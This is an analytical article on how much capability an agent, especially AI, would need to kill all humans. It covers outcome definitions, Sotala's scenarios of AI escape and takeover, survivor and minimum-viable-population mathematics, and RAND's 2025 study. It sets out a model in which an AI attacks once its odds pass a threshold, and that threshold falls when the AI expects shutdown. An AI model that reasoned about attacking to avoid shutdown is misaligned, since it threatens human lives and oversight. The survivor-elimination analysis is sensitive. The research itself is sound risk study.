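# Capability thresholds for human extinction: how much an agent would need to destroy a population

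## Which outcome is being estimated: extinction, collapse or loss of control

A capability threshold for human extinction is the minimum combination of ability, access and material means with which an agent could kill every living human, given the defences of the time. The agent may be a state, a group of people, an AI system, or many AI systems acting together. No experiment can show where the threshold lies, so researchers have to estimate it from evidence about populations, past disasters, organisations and machines. A related question is whether the agent could kill everyone without wrecking the infrastructure it relies on.

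The subject drew wide public attention in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. The post passed 150 million views, according to Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026). Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI backed it, while a senior Pentagon official dismissed it as a doom loop. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), his words made the warning far more explosive.

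Others replied that killing everyone is too hard. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that even if machines were superintelligent and had a motive, someone would still have to explain how this would lead to the death of the whole species. He had never seen anyone explain it well. In *So AI Is Going to Kill Us All. How, Exactly?* (2026), the commentator Rob Archer distinguished ending civilization from killing every human being.

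Much of this disagreement is between people who are estimating different things. Axios' explainer *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control. Even the warnings mix these meanings. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". The writer Cal Newport reprinted the sentence in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people. This is not okay*. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026), Sebastian Benthall asked which outcomes the words in parentheses might refer to.

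Benthall makes the question precise by writing risk as a product, R = H × E × V, where H is the hazard, E is the exposure (the value of what could be lost) and V is the vulnerability of that thing to the hazard. Extinction and domination by machines differ in E. They presumably also differ in V, because being numerous and widely spread may protect humanity from dying out but do little to protect its institutions.

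### Three outcomes

Extinction is the death of every human. Civilizational collapse is the loss of large-scale society and industry while some people survive. Disempowerment is the lasting loss of human influence over the future, whether or not people survive.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), a conceptual analysis, uses three endpoints close to these and adds some useful conditions. It defines extinction strictly, as no living member of *Homo sapiens* remaining. A disaster that killed billions but spared a few thousand people would not meet this definition. Neither would a disaster that left survivors unable to reproduce, at least until the last of them died. Concluding that their infertility would lead to extinction requires further assumptions about biology and the remaining technology.

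They count collapse as an endpoint only if it is irreversible, meaning that humanity has permanently lost the ability to preserve or rebuild a viable civilization. This is a demanding test because a collapse could last for centuries and still be recoverable, and recovery would not require restoring present institutions.

In the third endpoint, permanent disempowerment, people lose for good the means of taking back decisions they have delegated to machines. This can happen without anyone dying. People might be numerous and prosperous but have no realistic way to change the direction of events. Delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, since people delegate all the time and keep the means of taking decisions back.

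Evidence for one outcome is sometimes used as evidence for another. Suppose an assessor shows that some event would kill 99% of the world's more than eight billion people, leaving more than eighty million alive. This is very strong evidence for collapse, but much weaker evidence for extinction than it seems, because the survivors are not a random sample of humanity. They are the people who were hardest to kill, through isolation, preparation or luck, and they have already survived whatever killed the others. To support the claim that the event could kill everyone, the assessor would also need to show how the survivors could die.

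Critics also confuse these outcomes when they argue against all three on the grounds that some remote community would survive any disaster. They may well be right that one would. This is a serious objection to a claim of extinction, but it has little bearing on collapse and none on disempowerment.

The blogger Sean Goedecke argues that a person who thinks AI might wipe out 99 percent of humanity should want the same policies as a person who thinks it might wipe out everyone. That seems sensible, at least for anyone who does not put enormous weight on future generations. He adds that an AI able to kill almost everyone could probably kill the rest somehow, but an estimate of extinction has to establish this, and he assumes it.

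Sienicki and Sienicki give extinction a separate argument for this reason. Global disruption does not imply collapse, they write, and collapse does not imply extinction. People live far apart, they depend on infrastructure to different degrees, and some of them could adapt after the institutions around them had gone. For routes that pass through a disaster, the paper sets out a chain:

1. A hazardous process involving AI begins.
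2. It has consequential effects in the physical world.
3. The effects spread on a large scale.
4. Attempts to intervene fail.
5. A catastrophe on the scale of civilization follows.
6. Preservation and recovery fail as well.
7. The process reaches one of the three endpoints.

Each step in the chain needs its own evidence. Showing that an AI system performs very well on a scientific task provides evidence about the start of the chain but not about the later steps. Some steps can happen together, and extinction could occur without a separate stage of collapse, so the chain is more a checklist for arguments than a prediction about the order of events.

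The paper also puts the distinction into the language of probability. Let F be some specified hazardous process, and let Q be the probability of avoiding a given endpoint if F happens. For extinction,

P(extinction | F) = 1 − Q(extinction),

and the other two endpoints have their own Q. "Existential catastrophe", the permanent destruction or drastic curtailment of humanity's potential, then means that at least one of the three occurs. The separate Qs cannot simply be multiplied to give the chance of avoiding all three, because the endpoints may overlap and share causes.

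Suppose, with invented numbers, that F leads to extinction with probability 0.01, to irreversible collapse with probability 0.10 and to a permanent loss of human agency with probability 0.20. The chance of at least one of these outcomes is then between 0.20, if the two rarer outcomes occur only alongside the most likely one, and 0.31, if no two ever occur together. It would be correct to put the chance of existential catastrophe at 20 percent or more, but a reader who took the 20 percent as the chance of extinction would overestimate it by a factor of twenty. Each probability also needs a stated time period, because the chance of avoiding extinction for fifty years is different from the chance of avoiding it permanently.

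Researchers disagree about which outcomes to count. Barrett and Baum's *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) assumes, for the purposes of the model, that humanity losing control of its own destiny is not in itself a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki count permanent loss of that control as one of their three endpoints. Both choices are defensible, but two assessors who chose differently could agree on every fact about the world and still publish very different estimates.

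There is also disagreement about how quickly the catastrophe would happen. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts the conventional picture, in which an abrupt large-scale event ends humanity or ruins its prospects, with a catastrophe that accumulates gradually. A capability threshold fits the abrupt kind best, because an agent either has enough capability to carry out an attack or does not. If people lose influence over decades, through many decisions that each looked reasonable, there may be no date on which any particular agent crossed a threshold.

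### Could it, and would it want to

Whether an AI could kill everyone and whether it would want to are separate questions, but an answer to one is often offered as an answer to the other. According to Kaj Sotala's chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), most arguments for AI risk combine a capability claim (an AI could become able to seriously harm human welfare) with a value claim (an AI might act on values that conflict with humanity's). Deliberate harm requires both. The chapter examines the capability claim and mostly leaves the value claim to others.

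Sotala's best evidence that an agent can be capable of causing a catastrophe without causing one comes from humans. Some people in key positions could already kill on an enormous scale, using only ordinary intelligence. They have not done so, which Sotala attributes to their values. Fear of retaliation surely plays a part as well, but in either case the absence of a catastrophe is poor evidence that nobody could cause one.

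Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a badly specified objective, an unforeseen generalisation from training, a harmful user or a reckless institution could each produce catastrophic behaviour in an AI system with no hostility. An assessor therefore learns very little about capability by asking whether AI will hate humanity.

Motive does come back in at one place, which is the moment at which an agent would act. Sotala borrows a simple model from Carl Shulman. Let P be the AI's estimate of the chance that an attack would succeed, and let EU be expected utility, meaning how well an outcome serves the AI's goals on average. A rational AI attacks if

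P × EU(success) + (1 − P) × EU(failure) > EU(cooperation).

Provided that the AI prefers success to failure, a rearrangement gives the lowest chance of success at which an attack is worthwhile:

P > [EU(cooperation) − EU(failure)] / [EU(success) − EU(failure)].

Suppose an AI values a successful attack at 100, a failed attack at 0 and cooperation at 60 (the numbers are only for illustration). It attacks if it thinks its chance of success is above 60 percent. If it then learns that people plan to shut it down however well it behaves, so that cooperation is worth only 10, the threshold falls to 10 percent, even though its abilities have not changed and an attack is no more likely to succeed.

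Competition can lower the threshold in the same way. If several AI systems each expect a rival to seize power first, each has a reason to act early despite poor odds, because waiting makes the odds worse. Sotala describes a scenario in which many escaped systems of modest ability act early and cause catastrophic damage before people contain them. Other considerations raise the threshold, including the prospect of retaliation and of collateral damage to things the attacker needs or values.

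An agent's goals can also rule out some actions. An AI that valued the people now alive would have to take control without killing them, and Sotala expects gentler methods to demand more skill. The threshold for that AI might therefore be higher than for one indifferent to casualties. An assessor can account for this by stating the agent's constraints along with the outcome and asking only what the agent could achieve within them.

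### Domination, catastrophe and the capabilities that matter

The usual strong form of the capability claim comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 introduced the term decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology or other assets large enough to permit "complete world domination". Barrett and Baum built this concept into a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works back to the conditions that must hold for it to occur. The event at the top of their tree is catastrophe, which requires both that an AI become a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage and that its actions be unsafe.

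Sotala thinks the first condition is too strict, and gives a counterexample in which an AI launches an attack calculated to destroy human civilization. The attack kills all or much of humanity, and the AI is destroyed too. By Bostrom's definition, the AI never had a decisive advantage because it dominates nothing afterwards, yet hardly anyone would deny that this was a catastrophe.

The example matters for estimating extinction because it shows that killing everyone and ruling everyone are different tasks. An agent that aims to rule has to survive, hold off rivals and keep its own machines running. An agent that aims only to destroy doesn't have to do any of this, but it does have to reach every last person, which a ruler does not. It isn't obvious which is harder. The table compares the outcomes, using "takeover" to mean that an agent seizes effectively all power.

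| Outcome | Do people remain alive? | Does the agent have to survive? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | No | No |
| Irreversible collapse | Some do | No |
| Disempowerment | Possibly all of them | Usually, if it is to keep the influence people lost |
| Takeover | Possibly all of them | Yes |
| Catastrophe in Sotala's sense | Most may | No |

Sotala coins a weaker term, major strategic advantage, for the last row. It means a lead "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", where a catastrophic risk is one that could seriously damage human well-being across the globe and cause ten million deaths or more. The ten million figure comes from earlier work by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković.

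Ten million is a very large number of deaths, but it is only about one in every eight hundred people. An agent that has just reached a major strategic advantage may therefore be a long way from being able to cause extinction. The ratio alone isn't enough to work out how far, because difficulty may not grow in proportion to the number of deaths. Killing the last survivors may take more effort than killing the first billion people.

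Sotala, whose chapter also appeared in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024), grants that studying the stronger advantage is reasonable, because whoever can cope with an AI that might dominate the world can most likely cope with a weaker one. But if world domination turned out to be extremely improbable, readers might conclude that AI safety as a whole was irrelevant. Some defences might also be good enough to prevent domination but not a catastrophe. And a catastrophe that humanity survived could strain institutions and make coordination difficult, which would make it harder to deal with the next uncontrolled AI project and could so contribute to an existential catastrophe.

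The chapter's concept of crucial capabilities bears most directly on thresholds. People worry about superintelligence because it is assumed to have whatever mental abilities a takeover requires. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, a summary of the chapter, Sotala considers an AI with only those abilities. It might be mediocre at most things and still pose the same takeover risk as a superintelligence. Sotala names a few broad fields of ability that could do major damage but does not present the list as complete.

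An agent need excel only in the dimensions of intelligence that matter for the harm. This answers the common objection that intelligence has too many dimensions for any machine to be "superintelligent" in a meaningful sense. The danger could appear anywhere between narrow, specialised AI and superintelligence, so a general intelligence score is a poor proxy for the threshold. Sienicki and Sienicki reach a compatible view by considering deployment. They argue that a narrow ability can become consequential if it works through a powerful interface, while a system that excels at mathematics or science may have little influence outside the setting in which people use it.

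Sotala discusses crucial capabilities mainly as a route to a major strategic advantage, for which one or two strong abilities may well be enough. An agent aiming at extinction must also overcome intervention and adaptation and reach scattered survivors, and each of these may require a different ability or resources that no ability can replace. Killing everyone probably requires more crucial capabilities than killing ten million people, but nobody has listed them with any confidence.

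"Disjunctive" in the chapter's title means that any one of several routes would be enough to lead to disaster. Sotala lists several ways in which an AI might become capable enough. One system might improve very rapidly, through a sudden abundance of hardware, through faster machines designing faster machines, or through smarter machines designing smarter ones. A population of AI systems might trade and cooperate among themselves until they outgrew the human economy. People might gradually hand over power because automation is profitable. Or a system might acquire a crucial capability and little else. An AI might also come to act freely in several ways. It could escape, its developers could release it for profit or because they were confident in its safety, or it could formally remain an adviser whose advice people are afraid to reject.

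Sotala's argument is meant to answer critics who refute one elaborate story and treat the whole concern as refuted. It does so for catastrophe. For extinction, having more starting points raises the total probability, but every route must still pass through the same late stages, where intervention and recovery have to fail, and this long chain of conditions lowers the probability of each route. Sotala's argument is therefore strongest on how a catastrophe could begin, while Sienicki and Sienicki's caution applies mostly to the late stages.

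### Why the threshold moves

Sotala describes a capability as dangerous when it suffices to overcome existing defences. The offensive ability that would pose a major risk in a field therefore depends on the world's defensive ability in that field, and no fixed amount of skill or equipment marks the threshold. A system that could have overwhelmed the defences of 2018 might fail against those of 2026. The threshold can also fall if societies let their protections decay or come to depend on something fragile.

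Work on rivalry between states makes the same point. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper against racing to build superintelligence, says, "Advantage is necessarily relative." *Against racing to AGI* (2025) numbers the generations of AI from 1, today's, up to some very advanced N. A state with level N might have a decisive advantage over rivals still at level 1, but none over rivals just below N. Whether a given system crosses the threshold therefore depends on how advanced its rivals' systems are.

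*The Manhattan Trap* adds that for the leading state to gain a decisive military advantage over other states, its AI would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to make a credible threat of retaliation. That threat deters only attackers who mind being destroyed. It raises the threshold for domination considerably, but it may do nothing against an agent willing to die along with its victims, because it affects an attacker's motive rather than its capability. Defences that physically limit harm or help survivors to last work against both kinds of attacker. An assessor who refers to "existing defences" therefore needs to say which kind they mean.

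AI can strengthen both sides. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) holds that a system's potential for harm depends on the interplay between its technical characteristics, the settings in which people deploy it and the way its capabilities spread through society. Testing a model in isolation measures only part of this. Sienicki and Sienicki write the relation as a gap that changes with time,

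G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

in which the first term stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems and the second for society's combined capacity to understand, monitor, restrain and interrupt them. They are frank that neither term has an agreed unit, so the formula is shorthand. A growing gap does not prove that control is inadequate, because the margin may have been generous to begin with, and a constant gap can be unsafe from the start.

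Benthall questions whether much of this concerns AI at all. If a dangerous technology is feasible, that is for specialists in the field to establish, and AI may only bring forward the date when somebody achieves it. This seems right for harms of that kind. If so, an estimate should draw on the sciences of those dangers at least as much as on tests of AI models, and better public protections would help whoever the attacker was. The argument is weaker for harms that people could never have caused without AI, and Benthall recognises that fear of such harms is behind much of the alarm.

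An estimate, then, needs a stated outcome, a stated set of defences and a date. From there the work goes in this order:

1. Fix the outcome, the population and the period.
2. Count the likely survivors, and ask whether they could renew the species.
3. Test the known dangers against that outcome.
4. Weigh the coordination and resources that the agent would need.
5. Weigh the damage to the agent itself, including damage to the infrastructure it relies on.
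6. Compare killing with taking control first.
7. Set the result against what today's AI systems can do.

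## How many people would survive a catastrophe, and what extinction would take

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. A catastrophe that killed 99 percent of them would leave 82 million, roughly the population of Germany, and one that killed 99.99 percent would leave 820,000. Extinction leaves no survivors, so most of the difficulty in estimating it comes from the last small fraction of the population.

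| Share of people who die | Survivors |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.999% | 82,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
| 99.99999% | 820 |

Each row has a tenth as many survivors as the row above. Reducing 8.2 billion people to fewer than one takes about ten such steps, and killing 99 percent of them takes only two. Nobody knows how hard each step is compared with the one before, so we can't assume that two steps are a fifth of the effort. But the number of steps is a better guide than the percentage killed, which makes extinction look almost complete.

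Small errors also matter much more in predicting extinction than in ordinary estimates of casualties. Even a model that predicted the death toll of a global disaster to within one percentage point could not distinguish extinction from the survival of tens of millions of people.

The difference also matters morally. The 80,000 Hours interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that extinction would be a far greater tragedy than the deaths of 99 percent of people, because it would also prevent all future generations.

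### How few people could renew the species

In conservation biology, a minimum viable population is the smallest group that could be expected to persist. Estimates of its size depend on how long the group must last, how certain its survival must be and which dangers the calculation includes. Published estimates relevant to humans range from about a hundred to several thousand, largely because researchers made these choices differently.

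The lowest figures come from research on space travel. Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, simulated a voyage of 6,300 years and found that 98 people were enough for every simulated crew to survive, even with a disaster in the year 2500 that struck 30 percent of those aboard. This result depended on strict rules. Every year the program counted the people on the ship, adjusted the number of children each woman could have and blocked matings between close relatives. Birth rates can evidently matter more than the starting number, since even a crew of 14,000 died out after some 1,300 years under a fixed rule of about two children per woman.

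White (2017), in *A Model-Based Analysis of the Minimum Size of Demographically-Viable Hunter-Gatherer Populations*, simulated individual people marrying, having children and dying, using weekly time steps. A population of about 150 nearly always lasted 400 years. The only threat in the model is bad luck in births, deaths and the balance of the sexes, with no droughts, epidemics or distances separating potential partners. *HERITAGE* (2017), an earlier paper on space travel, reports a similar estimate by the anthropologist John Moore that a 200-year voyage would need 150 to 180 people.

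Harsher conditions raise the number of founders needed about tenfold. *Minimum founding populations for the first peopling of Sahul* (Bradshaw, Ulm and colleagues, 2019) models the people who first settled the Ice Age landmass that joined Australia, Tasmania and New Guinea, using birth and death rates from hunter-gatherer societies and adding occasional catastrophes. A founding group of 1,300 to 1,550 had about a 10 percent chance of falling below 50 people within 100 generations, or roughly 2,800 years. Under the model's basic rates, the population grew by only 0.37 percent a year and took almost two centuries to double, so a small group remained vulnerable to bad luck for a long time.

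Animal studies put the minimum viable population in the thousands. *Minimum viable population size* (Traill, Bradshaw and Brook, 2007) converted estimates for 212 species to a common standard, a 99 percent chance of lasting 40 generations, and found a median of 4,169 individuals. In its conversion formula, raising the required chance of survival from 90 to 99 percent multiplies the necessary population by about 8.6, and including the effects of inbreeding multiplies it by 3.4. These factors are rough, since the underlying model explained only about 6 percent of the variation between estimates. *Minimum viable population sizes and global extinction risk are unrelated* used a looser standard, a 90 percent chance of lasting 100 years, and found a median of 1,377 across 1,198 species.

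| Source | Minimum population | Standard of survival | Main assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 people | All simulated crews last 6,300 years | Managed breeding, one disaster |
| White | About 150 people | Nearly all populations last 400 years | Only chance in births, deaths and sex ratio |
| Bradshaw and colleagues | 1,300 to 1,550 people | About 90% stay above 50 people for 100 generations | Hunter-gatherer rates, with catastrophes |
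| Traill and colleagues | 4,169 individuals (median) | 99% last 40 generations | 212 species, with inbreeding and catastrophes |

Researchers have argued over whether a general figure for minimum viable population is possible. Traill, Brook and colleagues concluded in *Pragmatic population viability targets in a rapidly changing world* that populations need thousands of individuals, not hundreds. Flather, Hayward and colleagues (2011) found in *Minimum viable populations* that neither data nor theory supported 5,000 adults as a threshold for species in general. Brook, Bradshaw and colleagues replied in *Minimum viable population size* that they had never claimed there was a universal number.

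Some of the apparent disagreement comes from counting different things. Geneticists often use the effective population size, which is roughly the number of people who contribute to the next generation's genes and is usually much smaller than the number alive. The Conversation's *Even if you were the last rhino on Earth* explains a common rule that a population needs an effective size of at least 50 to avoid harmful inbreeding. Bradshaw and colleagues treat the effective size as about a tenth of the actual population. At that ratio, the rule would require about 500 living people.

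A population that falls below any of these figures is in danger but may still survive. *Living on the edge*, a study of Neanderthals, counts any population below 5,000 as extinct. Luisa Rodriguez, who published an analysis in 2020 of whether the collapse of civilization would lead to extinction, disagrees that such a minimum is a point of no return. She notes that about 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. *Bayesian Estimation of the Timing and Severity of a Population Bottleneck* (Chan, Anderson and Hadly, 2006) found that a South American rodent had declined by 99.7 percent, to an effective size of fewer than 300 females, and then persisted for at least 2,000 years.

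Such cases show that recovery is possible but not that it is likely, because the groups that died out left no descendants to study. White describes simulations by Moore in which groups of 4 to 60 people with low birth rates always died out eventually. With high birth rates, groups of ten that survived the first dangerous years often grew quickly. An agent that reduced humanity to a few hundred people would therefore have made extinction quite likely, but would not yet have caused it.

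### Many communities and a common cause

The survivors of a global catastrophe probably wouldn't live together. Suppose that 100 isolated communities remain, and that each has a 95 percent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, so that the loss of one tells us nothing about the others, the chance of losing them all is

0.95^100 ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6 percent. On average five communities would last. This is the strongest mathematical reason to doubt that a catastrophe would kill everyone, since even very poor odds for each community leave good odds that somebody survives.

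The result depends heavily on the assumed odds for each community, though. If each has a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance of losing all 100 rises to 37 percent, about sixty times higher than at 95 percent. Nobody can predict how a community would fare after civilization collapses well enough to tell 95 percent from 99.

Independence is an even bigger assumption. A common cause is a single event or weakness that defeats several protections at once. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of an event that destroys all 100 communities, and that other dangers are slightly milder, so that each community's overall chance of dying out is still 95 percent. The chance of losing them all is then

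0.10 + 0.90 × 0.944^100 ≈ 0.103.

No community is worse off than before, but extinction is about seventeen times more likely. Almost all of the risk now comes from the common cause, and adding another hundred communities would hardly reduce it.

An assessor's uncertainty has the same effect. Suppose the communities face separate dangers and all have the same chance of dying out, but the assessor can't tell whether that chance is 92 percent or 98 percent and thinks the two equally likely. The average is still 95 percent, but the chance of losing every community is now 6.6 percent. If the assessor has underestimated how hard it is to farm without industry, the mistake applies to all of them.

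*World ships* (2020) proposes dividing a spacecraft's travellers into separate villages of about 1,000 people, which would make it less likely that one catastrophe killed everyone. Because the villages would share a ship, the division would help against an outbreak of disease in one village but not against the loss of the ship.

Sharing resources can also create a common cause of failure. Rodriguez describes an experiment in which participants ran an imaginary company that supplied power to ten cities. Some could move surplus power from one city to another, which is efficient in normal times. Their systems were 35 times more likely than the others' to fail in all ten cities at once.

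A disaster able to destroy 95 percent of communities would not necessarily destroy the rest. A 95 percent chance of losing each community means a 95 percent chance of extinction only if their fates are perfectly linked. Some links between communities make extinction less likely than it would be if their fates were independent. When one group dies out, more of the remaining food is left for the others. Groups can also rescue each other. White notes that hunter-gatherers often live for part of the year in bands of fewer than 35 people, which are too small to last alone but survive because they exchange members.

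If all we know is that each of 100 communities has a 95 percent chance of dying out, the chance of losing them all could be anything from zero to 95 percent. The assessor has to look for actual common causes, because they can't be worked out from the separate chances.

### Would a collapse finish off the survivors?

Rodriguez's analysis is the most detailed attempt to follow survivors through the years after a catastrophe. She drew on published research, popular books and interviews with experts, though she says she had only one to ten hours for most topics. She asked whether each of three imaginary catastrophes, of increasing severity, would lead to extinction within about a generation. She used a world population of 8 billion, so her numbers are slightly lower than those in the table at the start of this section.

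| Share of people who die | Other damage | Survivors | Rodriguez's judgement of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | None to infrastructure or climate | 4 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | Major infrastructure damage and severe cooling | 800 million | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | Extensive infrastructure damage and temporary cooling | 800,000 | Fairly unlikely |

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, before considering damage to infrastructure or the climate.

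Much of her optimism rests on what she calls the grace period, the time during which survivors could live on stored food and other goods while they learned to farm or fish. Its length depends heavily on the number of survivors. Billions of people would use up the stocks within several months to a year, and she expects that many would die fighting over them. For 800,000 people, even the scarcest supplies would in theory last at least 50 years, so the limit would be their shelf life. A disaster that kills more people therefore gives each survivor more time, which is one reason the later steps towards extinction may be harder than the first.

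She also worked out how pessimistic a person would have to be to expect extinction. The table applies her method to 800,000 survivors, assuming whether one group survives doesn't affect whether the others do.

| How the survivors live | Extinction if each group has an 80% chance of dying out | If 90% | If 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 groups of 1,000 | Practically zero | Practically zero | 0.03% |
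| 80 groups of 10,000 | Practically zero | 0.02% | 45% |
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 17% | 43% | 92% |

A group of 100,000 should be much harder to wipe out than a group of 1,000, so the bottom row is less alarming than it looks. Rodriguez thinks 80 percent is the highest reasonable figure for a group of 100,000. She recognises that shared conditions, such as a colder climate or widespread distrust, would affect the groups together and make her results too optimistic.

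If the 800,000 survivors lived in bands of ten, no band could last on its own, so they would have to find each other. She calculates that a band would need to cross an area about the size of an English county to meet another, though this ignores seas and mountains and assumes that people are spread evenly and want to meet. Fear of disease or violence could keep them apart. Still, she considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of groups would all avoid each other for a generation.

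One reader of Rodriguez's analysis argued that losing half the population would not even cause a collapse, because it would double the stored food per person and the survivors could keep working the best half of the farmland. Another replied that frightened workers might stay at home and halt industry anyway. A third pointed out that Rodriguez expects fighting over supplies to reduce 4 billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million, yet her calculation for that case starts with all 4 billion. Starting it after the fighting would make the result less reassuring, but her most severe case, which starts with far fewer people, suggests that her conclusion would still hold.

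The more serious worry is that people today depend on industry in a way their ancestors did not. Rodriguez discusses European expeditions whose fit and well-supplied members starved in places where local people lived comfortably, because the Europeans lacked knowledge that local people had built up over generations. But one to two billion people live by subsistence farming, and she expects more than 50 million of them to have what they need to carry on without global infrastructure. Survivors elsewhere would have books, tools and time to learn. Her evidence is good enough to show that many people could feed themselves in an undamaged environment, but it is weaker for a damaged one.

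### Food after a nuclear war

Nuclear war is the best-studied case of a damaged environment. Smoke from burning cities could rise high into the atmosphere and block sunlight for years, causing crops to fail far from the fighting. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review, describes two teams that disagree about how bad this would be. Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Reisner and colleagues (2019) predicted less soot and less severe effects.

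Even the higher estimate is far from extinction. If 5 billion of today's 8.2 billion people died, 3.2 billion would remain, which falls short of even the first of the ten divisions described above. ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would severely weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats.

Rodriguez reaches a similar view. In the models she cites, one hemisphere cools by 10 to 30 °C but the other by only 5 to 10 °C, so some farming would probably remain possible. She expects the cooling to last ten years at most. She lists David Denkenberger among the experts who do not expect the population to fall below the viable minimum. Denkenberger directs ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people after global disasters. In a comment on her post, he confirmed this but called the probability of extinction "non-negligible".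 He pointed out that the crops best suited to a cold, dark climate mostly grow far from the places that would need them, so survivors might depend on long-distance cooperation just when it had broken down. He also estimated that food stocks just before the northern harvest would last about three months, half as long as at the end of the year.

How long the damage lasts may matter more than how severe it is at first. Stored food can carry people through a few bad years, and it lasts longer if there are fewer survivors, but it would eventually run out if the damage were permanent. The reassuring results about food all concern temporary cooling, so they don't apply to a catastrophe that made farming impossible for good.

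### Refuges

A refuge is a place where people could survive a catastrophe that killed most others. Islands are the usual suggestion because they are isolated. Research on ancient migrations suggests roughly how many people a refuge would need. Bradshaw and colleagues cite genetic estimates that the founders of New Zealand's Maori population included an effective 170 to 230 women. They also found that groups of about 130 people landing in Sahul every 70 years or so over seven centuries would have done about as well as 1,300 people arriving at once. Several small refuges could therefore form one viable population if their people eventually met.

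Under the conditions of that study, a refuge of about 1,300 people would have roughly a 10 percent chance of dwindling to almost nothing. If refuges were independent, the chance of all of them failing would be about 1 percent with two refuges and 0.1 percent with three. These gains disappear if the refuges depend on the same imported fuel or medicine, because one shortage could then make them all fail. Gathering everyone in the safest place would also let a single disaster reach them all, and Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes much more plausible if all the survivors live in one small region.

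### When the danger continues

In a review, ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has lasted, that the chance of natural hazards causing human extinction is below 1 in 870,000 per year, or 1 in 8,700 per century. Epidemics that followed European colonisation killed about 90 percent of the indigenous population of the Americas, according to another estimate in the review, but millions survived.

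But the record covers only natural hazards, and mostly a time before people depended on global industry. The review cites the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that the estimate leaves out how such hazards would interact with the weaknesses of modern civilization. The expert judgements the review reports for one class of deliberate harm range from "extremely low" to 1 in 30 over the coming century, and the historical record can't resolve that disagreement.

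Rodriguez's results have a similar limit, because she sets aside the possibility of a second catastrophe. Unlike an earthquake, an agent trying to cause extinction might go on to attack the people it missed, which would link the fates of communities that had nothing else in common. One of her readers thought most of the risk of extinction from war came from future conflicts in which arsenals were far deadlier and attacks on the survivors continued. Whether an agent could keep attacking depends on its own endurance and resources after the first attack, which studies of how survivors feed themselves can't show.

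## The RAND study of 2025, which tested three known dangers

In May 2025 Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the most explicit attempt so far to work out whether an AI could kill every human. They did the work at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation best known for its role in Cold War nuclear strategy. Vermeer, the lead author, also described the project for general readers in a Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

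The team began as sceptics. They hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered for an AI to wipe out with any tool it might have. They then tried to disprove this hypothesis.

One convincing scenario would refute this hypothesis, but no number of failed scenarios could prove it, since someone might always think of another. Because the hypothesis includes the word "conclusively", even a scenario that might well end in extinction would not refute it unless extinction were the clear outcome. The hypothesis could therefore survive every test even if the risk were substantial.

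RAND as a whole has no settled view on the matter. The Debrief describes an earlier panel of four RAND experts. Two believed that AI was not currently an irreversible threat, and one of them cited humanity's long record of resilience. The other two did see a threat to humanity's future, and noted that it could take forms other than extinction.

### The question and the method

Vermeer and colleagues examined whether an attempt at extinction could succeed, but not whether an AI would make one. They counted an attempt as successful only if everyone died, so a global catastrophe or the collapse of society did not qualify. Few other works address the capability threshold for extinction so directly.

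The RAND team preferred testing known dangers to forecasting. Forecasters often put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10 percent, and the team doubted that such figures help anyone make policy or reduce risk. Axios reports that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

The RAND team took three dangers commonly regarded as existential: nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. For each, they worked through how an AI might exploit it, what would stand in the way and whether anyone would survive. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls this wargaming, but Vermeer describes it as analysis. Unlike a forecast of 3 percent, this approach lets readers see which step is supposed to fail and argue about that step.

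### Three verdicts

| Danger | Verdict | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear war | Unlikely to cause extinction | Some people would probably survive even the largest war |
| Pandemics | Could not be ruled out | Isolated communities are the main obstacle, and the team could not show that they would always survive |
| Climate change | Ordinary warming would not cause extinction, but extreme deliberate interference could | People could move as the climate warmed, unless nowhere habitable remained |

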